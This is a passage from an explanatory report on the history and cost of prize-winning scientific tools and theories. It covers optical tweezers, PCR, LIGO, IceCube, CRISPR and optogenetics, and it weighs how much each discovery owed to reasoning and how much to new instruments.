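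The forward push still drove the beads along the beam. Ashkin first balanced it with a second beam from the opposite direction, and then with gravity, by pointing a single beam upwards. In 1986 he and his colleagues trapped beads with one beam without relying on gravity. They used a microscope lens to focus the laser very sharply. If a bead drifts past the focus, the light reaching it is spreading out. The bead bends this light to point more directly forward and recoils backward, towards the focus. If the cone of light is wide enough, this backward pull is stronger than the forward push and holds the bead in place.

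The trap could hold objects from a few tens of nanometres to tens of micrometres across. Ashkin soon used it on viruses and living cells, and switched from a green laser to an infrared one because infrared light did less damage.

### Measuring a force of five piconewtons

For small movements, a trapped bead behaves as if a spring held it:

*F* = κ*x*

The force on the bead is κ*x*, where *x* is its distance from the centre of the trap and κ is the trap's stiffness. If κ is 0.05 piconewtons per nanometre, the force on a bead 100 nanometres off centre is 5 piconewtons. The stiffness has to be measured separately. One way is to push the bead with flowing water, whose drag is easy to calculate, and see how far the bead moves.

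Svoboda, Schmidt and colleagues (1993), in *Direct observation of kinesin stepping by optical trapping interferometry*, used a trap to test whether kinesin moves in regular steps. They attached single kinesin molecules to silica beads and used the trap to place a bead on a microtubule. As the kinesin walked, it dragged the bead away from the centre of the trap. They tracked the bead by interferometry, which measures tiny displacements from the way light waves combine, as LIGO does on a much larger scale.

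The main difficulty was heat. Water molecules constantly knock the bead about, and the size of this jitter depends on the stiffness of the trap:

average of *x*² = *kT* / κ

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature *kT* is about 4.1 piconewton-nanometres. With the stiffness of 0.05 from the example above, the bead typically strays about 9 nm from the centre. A step of 8 nm would be hard to see in that.

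Steven Block, who led the work, recalled in The Scientist that the stiffness of the trap suppressed some of this noise. The link between the bead and the microtubule also tightens as the kinesin pulls, which steadies the bead further. Because the jitter is much faster than the walking, it partly averages out while the kinesin pauses between steps. The remaining signal showed the kinesin moving in steps of 8 nm.

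Measuring many kinesin molecules at once would not have given this result. They step at different moments, so their average movement is smooth. Averaging works in cryo-electron microscopy because the computer can line up the molecules first.

### A guess that turned out to be right

Kinesin's steps were less surprising than the structures and the actin rings. According to Block, researchers had long assumed that proteins like kinesin move in steps. They also knew that a microtubule consists of repeating units 8 nm long, so someone in 1990 could easily have guessed that the steps were 8 nm. But the units have two similar halves, so steps of 4 nm were also possible, as were steps of 16 nm if kinesin skipped a unit. Researchers could not tell from the older data which was right. *Detection of Sub-8-Nm Movements of Kinesin by High-Resolution Optical-Trap Microscopy* later confirmed the 8 nm steps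 but also reported smaller movements of about 5 nm, which the spacing of the units alone would not suggest.

Nobody could have worked out the force from the microtubule's structure. When kinesin pulls with 5 piconewtons over an 8 nm step, it does 40 piconewton-nanometres of work. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, provides roughly 100, so if kinesin uses one ATP per step, it can turn about 40% of the energy into work. A theorist could have calculated an upper limit on the force from the energy in ATP, but finding the actual value took a measurement.

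More surprisingly, when researchers pulled on a single DNA molecule with about 65 piconewtons, it suddenly lengthened to about 1.7 times its normal length. Chemists already knew DNA's structure in great detail, but they had not predicted this abrupt change from it.

With RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, theory was ahead. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski derived an equation for what happens when something pulls a system out of balance:

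average of e^(−*W*/*kT*) = e^(−Δ*F*/*kT*)

*W* is the work done in one pull, which varies from pull to pull, and Δ*F* is the fixed difference in free energy between start and finish. In 2002 researchers first tested Jarzynski's equality experimentally by repeatedly unfolding a single RNA molecule with optical tweezers. They confirmed what Jarzynski had derived by reasoning alone, but they could not have tested it properly without an instrument that measures the work in each pull.

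The optical trap needed little new theory. Maxwell's equations already implied both forces, and a sufficiently interested physicist could have calculated them once lasers existed in 1960. Ashkin started from the idea that laser light should push a bead, and then observed the sideways pull in the laboratory. The single-beam trap also began as a proposal for holding atoms, and he later built one that held beads.

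Much of the later progress came from making the apparatus more stable. By 2005 Block's group could detect steps of 3.4 Å, the distance from one letter of DNA to the next, as an enzyme copied a gene into RNA. Biologists already knew that the enzyme copies DNA letter by letter, so single-letter steps were the obvious guess. The group had to enclose the optics in helium to see them, because moving air disturbed the laser beams too much.

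## Where did prize-winning tools come from, and what did they take to build?

Some prize-winning tools began with a few hundred dollars' worth of parts, while LIGO cost more than $1 billion. The cheap tools seem most likely to support the view that reasoning drives science, because if almost anyone could have afforded the parts, the idea was probably what was missing.

Krauss counted the tools among Nobel-winning discoveries and compared the origins of ten tools that scientists had used especially often to make later prize-winning discoveries. The ten are X-ray diffraction, the ultracentrifuge, modern statistics, the particle accelerator, electrophoresis (which separates molecules with an electric field), the electron microscope, partition chromatography (which separates substances by how readily they dissolve in two different liquids), nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), the maser and PCR.

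He found that most of the ten began as ways around a limit of an older tool. Theodor Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge because the ultramicroscope, an instrument for spotting tiny particles, revealed too little about them. His student Arne Tiselius used the ultracentrifuge, found that it did not separate proteins well enough, and turned to electrophoresis. Ernst Ruska wanted a microscope that could show smaller things than the wavelength of light allows.

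The inventors were 34 years old on average, compared with 39 for other Nobel-winning discoverers. Only 40% of the inventors were professors at the time, compared with 69% of the other discoverers, and eight of the ten had trained in more than one field, compared with 54% of the others. Some worked outside the famous physics departments. Archer Martin and Richard Synge developed their chromatography at a research association for the wool industry, and Ronald Fisher developed his statistical methods at an agricultural research station.

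Several prototypes were very cheap. Krauss reports that Ernest Lawrence's first accelerator cost about $25, Felix Bloch's NMR spectrometer $450 and Charles Townes's maser $500, in the money of the time. The maser's parts would cost about $6,000 today. PCR cost at most a few hundred dollars.

These figures leave out salaries, buildings and whatever the laboratory already owned. They are also for first versions, which often weren't the ones used to make the famous findings. Lawrence's first accelerator would fit in one hand, but the two-mile machine at Stanford that was used to find evidence of particles inside the proton cost about $114 million in the 1960s.

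### PCR and the maser

A drop of blood contains too few copies of any one gene for most kinds of analysis. PCR makes more by repeating three steps. Heating the DNA to about 95 °C separates its two strands. As the mixture cools, short pieces of artificial DNA called primers stick to the strands at either end of the chosen stretch. An enzyme called a polymerase then extends each primer along its strand, which rebuilds the missing half. Every round can double the number of copies, so after *n* rounds one original gives up to

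copies = 2ⁿ

Thirty rounds make about a billion copies, and each round takes only minutes.

By his own account, Kary Mullis thought of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) in 1983 while driving to his cabin in northern California. He had a simple version working by the end of that year, using ingredients that molecular biologists already used. He and his colleagues at the biotech company Cetus took until 1985 to get it working well on a human gene and publish it, in a paper on diagnosing sickle-cell anaemia.

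The heat used in each round of PCR destroyed the original enzyme, so somebody had to add more every time. A replacement came from a bacterium that Thomas Brock had found in Yellowstone's hot springs in the 1960s. Its polymerase survives near-boiling water, so a machine could run all the rounds unattended.

PCR is probably the best example here of a tool delayed by the lack of an idea. Even so, Kjell Kleppe and colleagues in Gobind Khorana's laboratory had described much the same method in 1971, when primers were very laborious to make and biologists knew few gene sequences to target. Both problems had eased by the early 1980s, so many laboratories could have tried PCR, and a fast reasoner might have saved them a few years.

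The maser amplifies microwaves by stimulated emission, which STED microscopy also uses. High-energy molecules add energy to a passing wave, while low-energy molecules absorb energy from it. Normally more of the molecules are in the low-energy state, so the wave gains nothing overall. In 1951 Townes saw that he could remove the low-energy molecules. In his design, an electric field steers the high-energy molecules in ammonia gas into a metal box and the others away from it. Waves from a few molecules then trigger the rest to emit, and the microwaves build up.

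Charles Townes had the idea for the maser on a park bench in Washington and did the first calculation there. Building it at Columbia University with James Gordon and Herbert Zeiger took three years. About two years in, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, senior physicists in his department, told him it would not work and he should stop wasting money. Three years of two junior researchers' time would cost several hundred thousand dollars today, far more than the parts.

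Townes developed the maser because he wanted shorter waves than existing electronic tubes could produce, in order to study molecules. Krauss nonetheless describes it as a tool without a specific purpose, and the most famous early discovery made with it did come from a use Townes had not planned. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint microwaves left over from the early universe, which they had detected using an antenna with a maser amplifier.

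### What ten successes can show

Krauss chose the ten because each had led to at least four later Nobel-winning discoveries. He made one adjustment, including PCR as a powerful and more recent example instead of the particle detector, which was borderline. The other nine all date from 1954 or earlier, so the list mostly describes how people built tools when science was smaller and cheaper.

The rule also favours cheap tools. A tool usually has to spread to many laboratories to contribute to four or more prizes, and it spreads more easily if they can afford it. Accelerators met the threshold despite their cost, but a single detector at the South Pole probably never could.

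The finding that eight in ten inventors had trained in several fields is weaker than it looks. Townes counts as trained in two fields because he had studied modern languages as well as physics. Fisher had only a bachelor's degree, which Krauss lists as astronomy with a specialisation in mathematics. If neither is counted as broadly trained, the figure falls to six in ten, close to the 54% for other laureates. Even eight in ten could be luck, because if each inventor had a 54% chance of having trained in several fields, a group of ten would include eight or more such people about 9% of the time.

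Ekers (2010) recounts in *Big and Small* that Martin Harwit found something similar in astronomy. People trained outside the field were more likely to find new phenomena, and observers often built their own instruments. This makes Krauss's finding more believable, but Harwit, like Krauss, studied only successful discoveries.

Neither can show what makes a toolmaker succeed without a comparison to toolmakers who failed. Suppose 80% of the people who tried and failed to build an important tool had also trained in two fields. Broad training would then make no difference to success, yet Krauss's data would look the same. He acknowledges that we see only the methods that reach publication. A better study would start with proposals for new instruments, perhaps from a funding agency's files, and track what became of each one.

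Such a study would include people like Joseph Weber, an electrical engineer with a doctorate in physics. In 1952 he gave a public talk on the principle behind the maser, but he did not build one. He later hung large aluminium cylinders that were supposed to ring when a gravitational wave passed, and from 1969 he reported detections that no other group could reproduce. He was as practical and as broadly trained as the people on Krauss's list, but neither idea won him a Nobel prize.

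Krauss's claim that tools begin as fixes for older tools is hard to test, because almost any new tool does something that older ones could not. X-ray diffraction fits the claim badly. It began with Max von Laue, a theorist, who reasoned that if X-rays were waves, the regular rows of atoms in a crystal should scatter them into a pattern. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping did the experiment for him in 1912. X-ray diffraction is also an exception to Krauss's view that new tools come from applied researchers and generally not from theorists.

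### Light switches from algae

Nearly all the important parts of some tools come from living things, as did the enzyme that made PCR convenient. In optogenetics, researchers put the gene for a light-sensitive protein into a harmless virus, together with a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on only in certain kinds of cell. They inject the virus into an animal's brain and shine light through a thin optical fibre, and only the chosen kinds of nerve cell respond.

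Francis Crick suggested in 1999 that scientists might control nerve cells with light, though he called the idea "rather far fetched", according to the Lasker Foundation, which gave three of the field's pioneers a prize in 2021. A single-celled alga already contained a suitable protein, which biologists found through three decades of work mostly unrelated to the brain.

In 1969 Dieter Oesterhelt was studying the purple membrane of a microbe that lives in very salty water, and noticed that certain solvents made the colour fade. A colleague mentioned that frogs' eyes also lose their colour in strong light. Oesterhelt guessed that the membrane contained retinal, the small molecule that lets animals' eyes detect light, and his experiments confirmed it. When light hits the membrane's protein, bacteriorhodopsin, the retinal changes shape and the protein pumps a proton out of the cell. Henderson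 later used bacteriorhodopsin in electron microscopy.

A pump like this moves one ion for each particle of light. Firing a nerve cell takes a larger current, which is easier to get from a channel because it lets many ions through while it is open.

The alga *Chlamydomonas* had such a channel. Kenneth Foster showed that the alga could not steer by light without retinal, and that it recovered when he supplied a substitute. Peter Hegemann then tried to isolate the protein responsible. According to The Scientist's *The Chance Discovery that Revolutionized Neuroscience*, he failed because the alga makes very little of the protein and it is unstable. His group instead measured electric currents, using a mutant without a cell wall and a pipette that isolated one patch of the cell at a time.

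They first concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that the light sensor must send a signal to a separate channel, as in animals' eyes. More accurate recordings showed that the current started too soon after a flash for a signal to pass between two proteins. Hegemann proposed that the sensor and the channel were a single protein.

He couldn't test this without the gene. In 2000 other scientists assembled a collection of the alga's DNA sequences, and he found one that resembled bacteriorhodopsin's. With Georg Nagel and Ernst Bamberg he put it into frogs' eggs, and the eggs then responded electrically to light. They published this in 2002 and a year later reported a second channel, which also worked in mammalian cells.

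By then other people were already trying to control nerve cells with light. According to the Japan Prize, Gero Miesenböck did so in 2002 with a different set of light-sensitive proteins, but his method needed several components. Karl Deisseroth's group used the single algal protein and published in 2005. They could trigger signals in rats' nerve cells with millisecond precision, according to Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026). Four other groups reported similar results within the following year. Evidently many researchers already had the idea but needed the protein to carry it out.

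The protein works only with retinal, and no one knew whether an adult mammal's brain contains enough of it until experiments in living animals showed that it does. In 2007 Deisseroth's group used blue light to make rodents' whiskers twitch, and later that year the method worked in mice that could move freely.

Reasoning became more productive once researchers had detailed data. In 2012 researchers worked out the channel's structure and saw that the amino acids lining it repel negative ions. Deisseroth and Hegemann separately redesigned the protein to let in negative chloride ions, which stop a nerve cell from firing. Until then, optogenetics had been much better at switching cells on than off.

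### CRISPR, from bacteria

CRISPR also came out of a long search through microbes. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka were studying a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* when they found a short sequence nearby that repeated several times, with different DNA in the gaps. Francisco Mojica found similar repeats in salt-loving microbes in Spain. In 2005 he and two other groups searched public databases for the DNA in the gaps and found that some of it matched DNA from viruses.

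That suggested a defence system. In 2007 researchers at Danisco, a company that sold bacteria for making yoghurt, confirmed it by exposing their bacteria to viruses. The survivors had added pieces of viral DNA between their repeats and become immune. In 2011 Emmanuelle Charpentier reported a previously unknown piece of RNA that the system needs. A year later she and Jennifer Doudna fused it with the RNA that recognises the virus, and used the combined RNA to cut DNA at places they chose.

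The tool has two parts, a protein called Cas9 and a guide made of RNA. Cas9 binds to a short fixed sequence in the DNA and cuts both strands if the letters next to that sequence match about 20 letters of the guide. The cell often makes a small mistake when it repairs the cut, which disables the gene. Researchers can also supply a piece of DNA for the cell to copy into the gap.

Twenty letters are enough to pick out a single place in most cases. DNA has four letters, so the number of possible sequences is

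4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

The human genome has about 3 billion positions, or 6 billion counting both strands. If its letters were random, a given 20-letter sequence would have about a 0.6% chance of also appearing elsewhere. Real genomes contain many repeats, and Cas9 sometimes cuts despite a mismatch, so researchers still have to check for cuts in the wrong place.

Before CRISPR, biologists could edit genes with artificial proteins, but they had to build a new protein for every target. With CRISPR they only need a new guide RNA, which they can order cheaply. Charpentier and Doudna's clever design took about a year once the last part was known, but finding the parts had taken more than twenty years. Someone in 1990 could have wished for a DNA cutter guided by RNA, but could not have deduced that bacteria contain one.

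### Why some tools became enormous

Ekers plotted the ten astronomical discoveries that had won Nobel prizes by 2006 and found that the instruments behind them grew over time. Victor Hess discovered cosmic rays in 1912 by carrying an electroscope up in a balloon, while the 2006 physics prize went to leaders of work done with a NASA satellite. Ten is a small sample, and Ekers judged the scale of each project subjectively, but there is a good reason to expect the pattern. Once small instruments have made the discoveries they can, the next discovery needs a better instrument. Sometimes new technology makes one affordable. Otherwise researchers have to pool the resources of an institute, a country or several countries.

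### LIGO

A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it at right angles. Physicists describe its size by the strain *h*, the change in a length divided by the length itself:

*h* = Δ*L* / *L*

The wave that LIGO detected in 2015 had a strain of about 10⁻²¹. Each arm of a LIGO detector is 4 km long, so the change in length was

Δ*L* = 10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m

This is about 1/400 of the width of a proton. Krauss's smaller figure of 1/10,000 is closer to the smallest change the detectors can register.

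An interferometer measures small changes in length by comparing its two arms. A mirror that lets half the light through splits a laser beam in two. The halves travel down arms at right angles, bounce off mirrors and come back. Where they meet, the peaks of one wave fall on the troughs of the other, so hardly any light reaches the detector. If one arm becomes slightly longer than the other, the waves no longer cancel completely, and some light gets through.

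The light arrives as separate photons, and their number fluctuates at random. With *N* photons, a wavelength λ and *b* round trips along the arms, the error in length is roughly

error ≈ λ / (4π*b*√*N*)

LIGO's laser has a wavelength of about 10⁻⁶ m. In 2015 it sent 20 watts into the detector, or about 10¹⁸ photons in a hundredth of a second. If each photon made only one round trip, the error would be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, twenty times the signal. So the designers added mirrors that keep the light in each arm for the equivalent of nearly 300 round trips, and another mirror that sends returning light back in, which raised the power at the splitting mirror to about 700 watts. With those figures, the error falls to about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ m, well below the signal.

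Other disturbances, such as the constant shaking of the ground, are harder to remove by calculation. The ground moves by far more than 10⁻¹⁸ m, so each mirror hangs as a pendulum. If a pendulum naturally swings at *f*₀ and the ground shakes at a higher frequency *f*, only about (*f*₀/*f*)² of the motion reaches the mirror. A pendulum that swings once a second reduces a vibration of ten cycles per second by a factor of a hundred, and a chain of four reduces it by a factor of about a hundred million. LIGO hangs its mirrors from four-stage pendulums on platforms that sense the ground's motion and counteract it.

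Heat makes the atoms in LIGO's mirrors and their supports jiggle. The builders used very pure glass, even for the fibres that hold the mirrors up, because it confines most of that motion to a few narrow frequency bands. The laser beams run through vacuum pipes because air would disturb them. More laser power reduces the photon error but also makes the light push the mirrors about more, which is one reason the mirrors weigh 40 kg. A passing lorry can look like a signal in one detector, so LIGO has two, about 3,000 km apart. A real gravitational wave has to reach both within a hundredth of a second.

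Rainer Weiss analysed most of these disturbances in a 1972 report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two Soviet physicists had suggested using interferometers ten years earlier. Most of the argument for LIGO had therefore been written down 43 years before the detection. Groups in the United States and Europe then built prototypes with arms from about a metre to 40 metres long, and learned to keep the mirrors aligned and the laser steady.

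Funding was also slow to come. Some astronomers objected that LIGO would take money from telescopes that were certain to produce results. Construction began in 1994. The first detectors ran from 2002 to 2010, and the builders then replaced most of the equipment inside to upgrade them. By the detection in 2015, the US National Science Foundation had spent about $1.1 billion, including research and running costs.

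The upgrade mattered so much because a wave weakens in proportion to the distance it travels. A detector three times as sensitive can detect the same event from three times as far away, so it covers 27 times as much space. The new detectors found three collisions between black holes in their first four months. At a third of that sensitivity, finding one would have taken about three years on average.

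LIGO required a great deal of thinking after 1972 to invent control systems, improve mirror coatings and calculate the signal that colliding black holes should produce. But much of this thinking was in response to problems that appeared only when a prototype didn't work as expected.

### IceCube

IceCube's basic idea is older than Halzen's 1988 proposal. Around 1960, Moisey Markov suggested that physicists could catch neutrinos in a large natural body of water or ice, according to *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026). Light travels through ice at about three quarters of its speed in empty space. Charged particles that move through the ice faster than that give off a flash of blue light called Cherenkov radiation, much as a supersonic aircraft makes a sonic boom, and this flash reveals the neutrino.

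The sensors measure how much light arrives and when. The amount gives an estimate of the energy deposited in the ice, and the differences in arrival time give the neutrino's direction (郭, 朱 and 张, 2026, *在南极深冰下，等一封宇宙来信*). IceCube's cables are about 125 m apart, and light crosses that distance in ice in about half a microsecond, so the timing has to be very precise.

Halzen worked out the 1988 design with John Learned of the University of Hawaii, whose colleagues were trying to build a similar detector in the deep ocean. Xataka's *En 2010 convirtió la Antártida en un detector de partículas fantasma* (2026) points out that radioactive substances in sea water give off their own light, marine animals can interfere with the equipment, and working from a moving surface is difficult. The Hawaiian team lowered a cable of sensors in 1993, but water leaked in and the cable soon failed. The US government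 ended the project a couple of years later, although its physics was sound.

Halzen's group also had trouble with ice, which they first tried in a smaller detector called AMANDA. In the 1993–94 season they put sensors 800 to 1,000 m down, where air bubbles scattered the light so badly that they could not reconstruct where it came from. Further down, the pressure makes the bubbles disappear, and sensors below about 1,500 m worked well. AMANDA detected neutrinos from the atmosphere, but it was too small to find the rare ones from distant space.

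The IceCube team melted 86 holes in the ice with hot water, a technique they learned from glaciologists, and lowered a cable with 60 sensors into each hole before it froze again. The main array lies between 1,450 and 2,450 m below the surface. The crew could drill only in the Antarctic summer. They installed one cable in the first season and 20 in the sixth, and finished in the seventh. Construction cost about $279 million, most of it from the United States.

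Halzen said after winning the prize that the greatest risk was that a cubic kilometre might be too small, because no one knew how many cosmic neutrinos there were. Cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere also produce neutrinos, and IceCube records about 100,000 of these each year, so the team had to look for neutrinos too energetic to have come from the atmosphere. In 2013 they reported two, which had arrived in August 2011 and January 2012. Later that year they had 28 candidates from two years of data, compared with the roughly 11 they expected from the atmosphere.

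### Times and costs compared

In the table, "idea" means the first proposal that led fairly directly to the tool, and "finding" means an early result that mattered outside the group that built the tool. Both involve some judgement.

| Tool | Idea | Working tool | First major finding | Cost | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 1983 | 1985 (2 years) | Test for the sickle-cell mutation, 1985 (same year) | A few hundred dollars for materials | Getting it to work on human DNA |
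| Maser | 1951 | 1954 (3 years) | Radiation from the early universe, 1965 (11 years) | About $500 for parts | Building and adjusting the device |
| Optogenetics | 1999 | 2005 (6 years) | Cells that wake sleeping mice, 2007 (2 years) | No overall figure | Finding the algal protein |
| CRISPR | 2012 | 2013 (1 year) | Searches for genes that human cells need, 2014 (1 year) | No overall figure | Finding the bacterial system, before 2012 |
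| LIGO | 1972 | 2015 (43 years) | Gravitational waves, 2015 (same year) | About $1.1 billion | Prototypes, funding, construction and an upgrade |
| IceCube | 1988 | 2011 (23 years) | Neutrinos from distant space, 2013 (2 years) | About $279 million | Tests in ice, funding and drilling |

How long a tool seems to have taken depends heavily on the starting date. CRISPR looks like the fastest of the six because nobody could propose it until the biology was nearly complete. But it took 26 years if we count from Ishino's repeats, and optogenetics took 36 if we count from Oesterhelt's purple membrane. By that count, both belong with slow projects like LIGO and IceCube, although their equipment was far cheaper.

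Faster thinking could have brought PCR forward by a few years, and perhaps the maser too, since physicists had known about stimulated emission since 1917 and had good microwave equipment by the end of the Second World War. For optogenetics and CRISPR, it could have helped researchers choose which microbes to study and notice the matches between CRISPR sequences and viral DNA sooner, but only after somebody had sequenced the DNA. It would not have let IceCube's drillers work through the winter.

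## Which prizes came from theory or from data that already existed?

Theory prizes make up about a quarter of recent physics awards but are much rarer in the other two fields. The table compares Greenwald's count with this report's classification.

| Field | Theory awards, 1991–2011 (Greenwald) | Theory awards, 2014–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 8 of 28 (29%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Chemistry | 4 of 26 (15%) | 0 of 15 |
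| Physiology or medicine | 2 of 23 (9%) | 0 of 14 |
| All three | 14 of 77 (18%) | 4 of 46 (9%) |

The apparent fall may not be real, because Greenwald counted more kinds of work as theory. He included Charles Kao's 2009 physics award for calculations that showed how to send light a long way through glass fibres and led to a useful product. He also included the 1995 chemistry prize. Two of its winners, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would thin the ozone layer. They relied largely on reaction rates that other chemists had measured, so their discovery also came from existing data.

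Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age dynamics in scientific creativity*, found that theory's share of prizes changed over time within each field, most clearly in physics around the rise of quantum mechanics. About twice as many experimenters as theorists won the physics prize in the twentieth century. But Karazija and Momkauskaitė (2004), in *The Nobel prize in physics*, calculated that an individual theorist had a better chance of winning, presumably because there are fewer theorists. The two-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence that the committee undervalues theory.

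Krauss found a lower share, with 5% of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries (about 27, some of them in economics) using neither observation nor experiment. He looked at how the discoverers worked, whereas Greenwald looked at what the award was for, so a theorist who explained other people's measurements can count as having used observation in Krauss's figures.

Krauss also found that 95% of the discoveries used observation and 82% used experiment, so roughly 13% used observation but not experiment. On his definitions, discoveries from existing data should all fall within that 13% or the 5% that didn't use observation, so they make up at most about 18% of the total. The true share is probably far lower, because the 13% includes discoveries such as pulsars, which astronomers found by making new observations.

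### Observed first or predicted first

*Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) sorts the 71 awards within the 53 physics prizes from 1972 to 2024 into four categories. Of these, 33 awards (46%) honoured the discovery of a natural kind (a type of thing that exists in nature whatever we call it) or of a new property of one. Another 27 (38%) went to instruments and inventions, 10 to general theory and one to climate modelling. The 38% is higher than most narrow counts for physics, but with only four categories, products such as the blue LED presumably had to be counted as inventions.

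Theorists alone won the prizes for eight of the 33 discoveries. Adding the 10 awards for general theory gives 18 out of 71, or 25%, which agrees well with the table.

Schindler uses Kuhn's distinction between two types of discovery. In a "that-what" discovery, researchers observe that something is there and then work out what it is. In a "what-that" discovery, a theory describes the thing first and somebody later observes that it exists. He counted 19 that-what and 14 what-that discoveries.

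The median wait for a correct explanation was one year when the observation came first, compared with 38 years for an observation when the theory came first. Schindler argues that this is because new concepts can be easy to develop, while the experiments that test them can be very hard to build. One exception is superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, which physicists needed 46 years to explain.

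Judging by these numbers, measuring usually seems to have been the slow part, but they come from a selected sample. The prizes leave out things scientists have observed and still cannot explain, such as dark matter, and predictions that no experiment has confirmed. Schindler adds that the committee may prefer predictions that were especially hard to test, which would lengthen the 38 years.

### Penrose's proof about black holes

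In 1965 Roger Penrose proved that, if general relativity is right, a star that collapses far enough must produce a singularity, where space and time end and the theory stops working. Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder had shown in 1939 that this would happen to a perfectly round cloud of dust. Real stars are lumpy and rotate, so many physicists suspected that the falling matter would miss the centre and fly out again.

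Penrose's argument doesn't require a round star. It begins with what he called a trapped surface. Imagine a sphere that gives off a flash of light. One shell of light travels inwards and shrinks, while another travels outwards and normally grows. If enough mass lies inside the sphere, gravity makes the outgoing shell shrink too. For a mass *M* that does not rotate, this happens inside the radius

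*r* = 2*GM* / *c*²

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. For the Sun, *r* is about 3 km. Small irregularities in the star make no difference, since both shells will still shrink.

The next step concerns how gravity focuses light. Let θ be the rate at which the area of a bundle of rays grows, as a fraction of that area, and let *s* be the distance along the rays. As long as energy is never negative,

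dθ/d*s* ≤ −θ² / 2

For a shrinking bundle, θ starts at a negative value −θ₀. By the inequality, θ must then fall to minus infinity within a distance of 2/θ₀, so neighbouring rays must cross.

If every ray lasted long enough to cross its neighbours, the region that the flash could affect would have a finite, closed boundary, like the surface of a ball. Penrose showed that in a universe with infinite space, this boundary would also have to fit into that space without folding or tearing. That is impossible, just as a ball's whole surface can't be pressed flat onto a plane. So there must be a singularity, meaning that at least one ray ends before it crosses another.

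Penrose's proof needed no new data. The discovery of quasars, which are extremely bright and distant objects, had increased physicists' interest in gravitational collapse in 1963, but Penrose used no measurements of them. The proof relied on general relativity, which dates from 1915, and the focusing equation, which dates from 1955, so somebody could have found it several years earlier.

In 2020, 55 years after his proof, the Academy honoured Penrose for discovering that black hole formation is "a robust prediction" of general relativity (The National, *Nobel prize for physics the full list of winners*, 2022). Reinhard Genzel and Andrea Ghez shared the other half of the prize for finding a very heavy, compact object at the centre of our galaxy. They had tracked stars around it since the 1990s, using large telescopes and cameras that could overcome atmospheric blurring. The committee was probably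 waiting for good evidence that black holes exist, which did require new instruments.

### The Higgs mechanism

The Higgs mechanism solved a problem with the particles that carry forces. A force carried by a particle of mass *m* reaches a distance of roughly

range ≈ *ħ* / (*mc*)

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A massless carrier therefore gives a force of unlimited range. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published an elegant theory of forces in which the carriers had no mass, although the nuclear force they wanted to explain has a very short range. Simply adding a mass to the equations spoiled the symmetry on which the theory was based.

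In 1964 Robert Brout and François Englert, Peter Higgs, and a third group each found a way round this. They proposed a field φ that fills all of space. Its energy has the form

*V* = −*a*φ² + *b*φ⁴

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers. This energy is lowest when φ² = *a*/(2*b*), so even empty space contains some of the field. Force carriers that interact with the field behave as if they had mass, and the equations keep their symmetry.

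The idea came partly from superconductors, in which magnetic forces also become short-range. The puzzle and a useful analogy therefore came from earlier measurements, and the theorists worked out how the mechanism could operate in particle physics.

The theory also implied a new particle, a ripple in the field, but did not predict its mass, which depends on *b*. No earlier measurement had fixed *b*, so experimenters had to search a wide range of energies. They had not found the particle when CERN's previous large collider closed in 2000. They found it in 2012 with that collider's successor, the Large Hadron Collider, at about 133 times the mass of a proton.

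Reasoning alone could not have settled whether the Higgs particle exists. Wells (2026) explains in *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* that physicists had many alternative theories without the particle, and that its discovery ruled them out. Englert and Higgs received the prize the year after the discovery, so they had to wait for a new instrument.

The physics committee does not always wait so long. It honoured Sheldon Glashow, Abdus Salam and Steven Weinberg in 1979 for a theory that uses the Higgs mechanism. By then experiments had confirmed one of the theory's main predictions, but they did not detect the heavy force carriers it also predicted until 1983.

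### The double helix

Watson and Crick had several kinds of measurements to work with. Franklin's X-ray pictures had the cross-shaped pattern that a helix produces. They also showed that the helix made a full turn every 34 Å and a step every 3.4 Å, or ten steps per turn. Crick inferred from the symmetry Franklin had measured in another form of DNA that the molecule had two chains running in opposite directions. Erwin Chargaff had measured the four bases, or "letters", of DNA and found about as much adenine as thymine, and about as much guanine as cytosine.

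No picture showed how the bases fitted together. Watson tried cardboard cut-outs but had two of the bases in the wrong chemical form until a colleague, Jerry Donohue, corrected him. With the right shapes, adenine paired with thymine and guanine with cytosine, and both pairs had the same width. This pairing explained Chargaff's ratios and allowed the bases along a chain to come in any order. It also suggested how cells copy DNA, because the order of bases on one chain determines the order on the other.

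Good data mattered as much as clever model-building in finding the structure of DNA. Linus Pauling, probably the best model-builder in chemistry, relied on older X-ray pictures and early in 1953 published a structure with three chains, which was wrong. Watson and Crick had built a similar model in 1951, and it was wrong too. Franklin had the best data, and her notebooks show that by late February 1953 she had also concluded that DNA has two chains. Without Watson and Crick, she or someone else would probably have found the full structure within a year or two.

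The prize came nine years after the model and did not depend on a new instrument. In the meantime, Wilkins's group had tested the structure with better X-ray data. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl used an ultracentrifuge, a machine invented more than thirty years earlier, to show that each new DNA molecule keeps one old chain, as the model implied.

### AlphaFold

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of the AI company Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which are folded chains of amino acids. Christian Anfinsen showed around 1960 that an unfolded enzyme can regain its shape by itself, so the order of the amino acids must largely determine the shape. For decades afterwards, nobody could reliably calculate the shape from that order.

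The prize-winning version, AlphaFold2, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for similar sequences, mostly from other species. These contain clues about which parts of the protein touch. If a mutation replaces one amino acid with a larger one, a neighbour may have to become smaller for the protein to keep working. So two positions that tend to change together are probably close in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. The program can also use measured structures of related proteins as templates.

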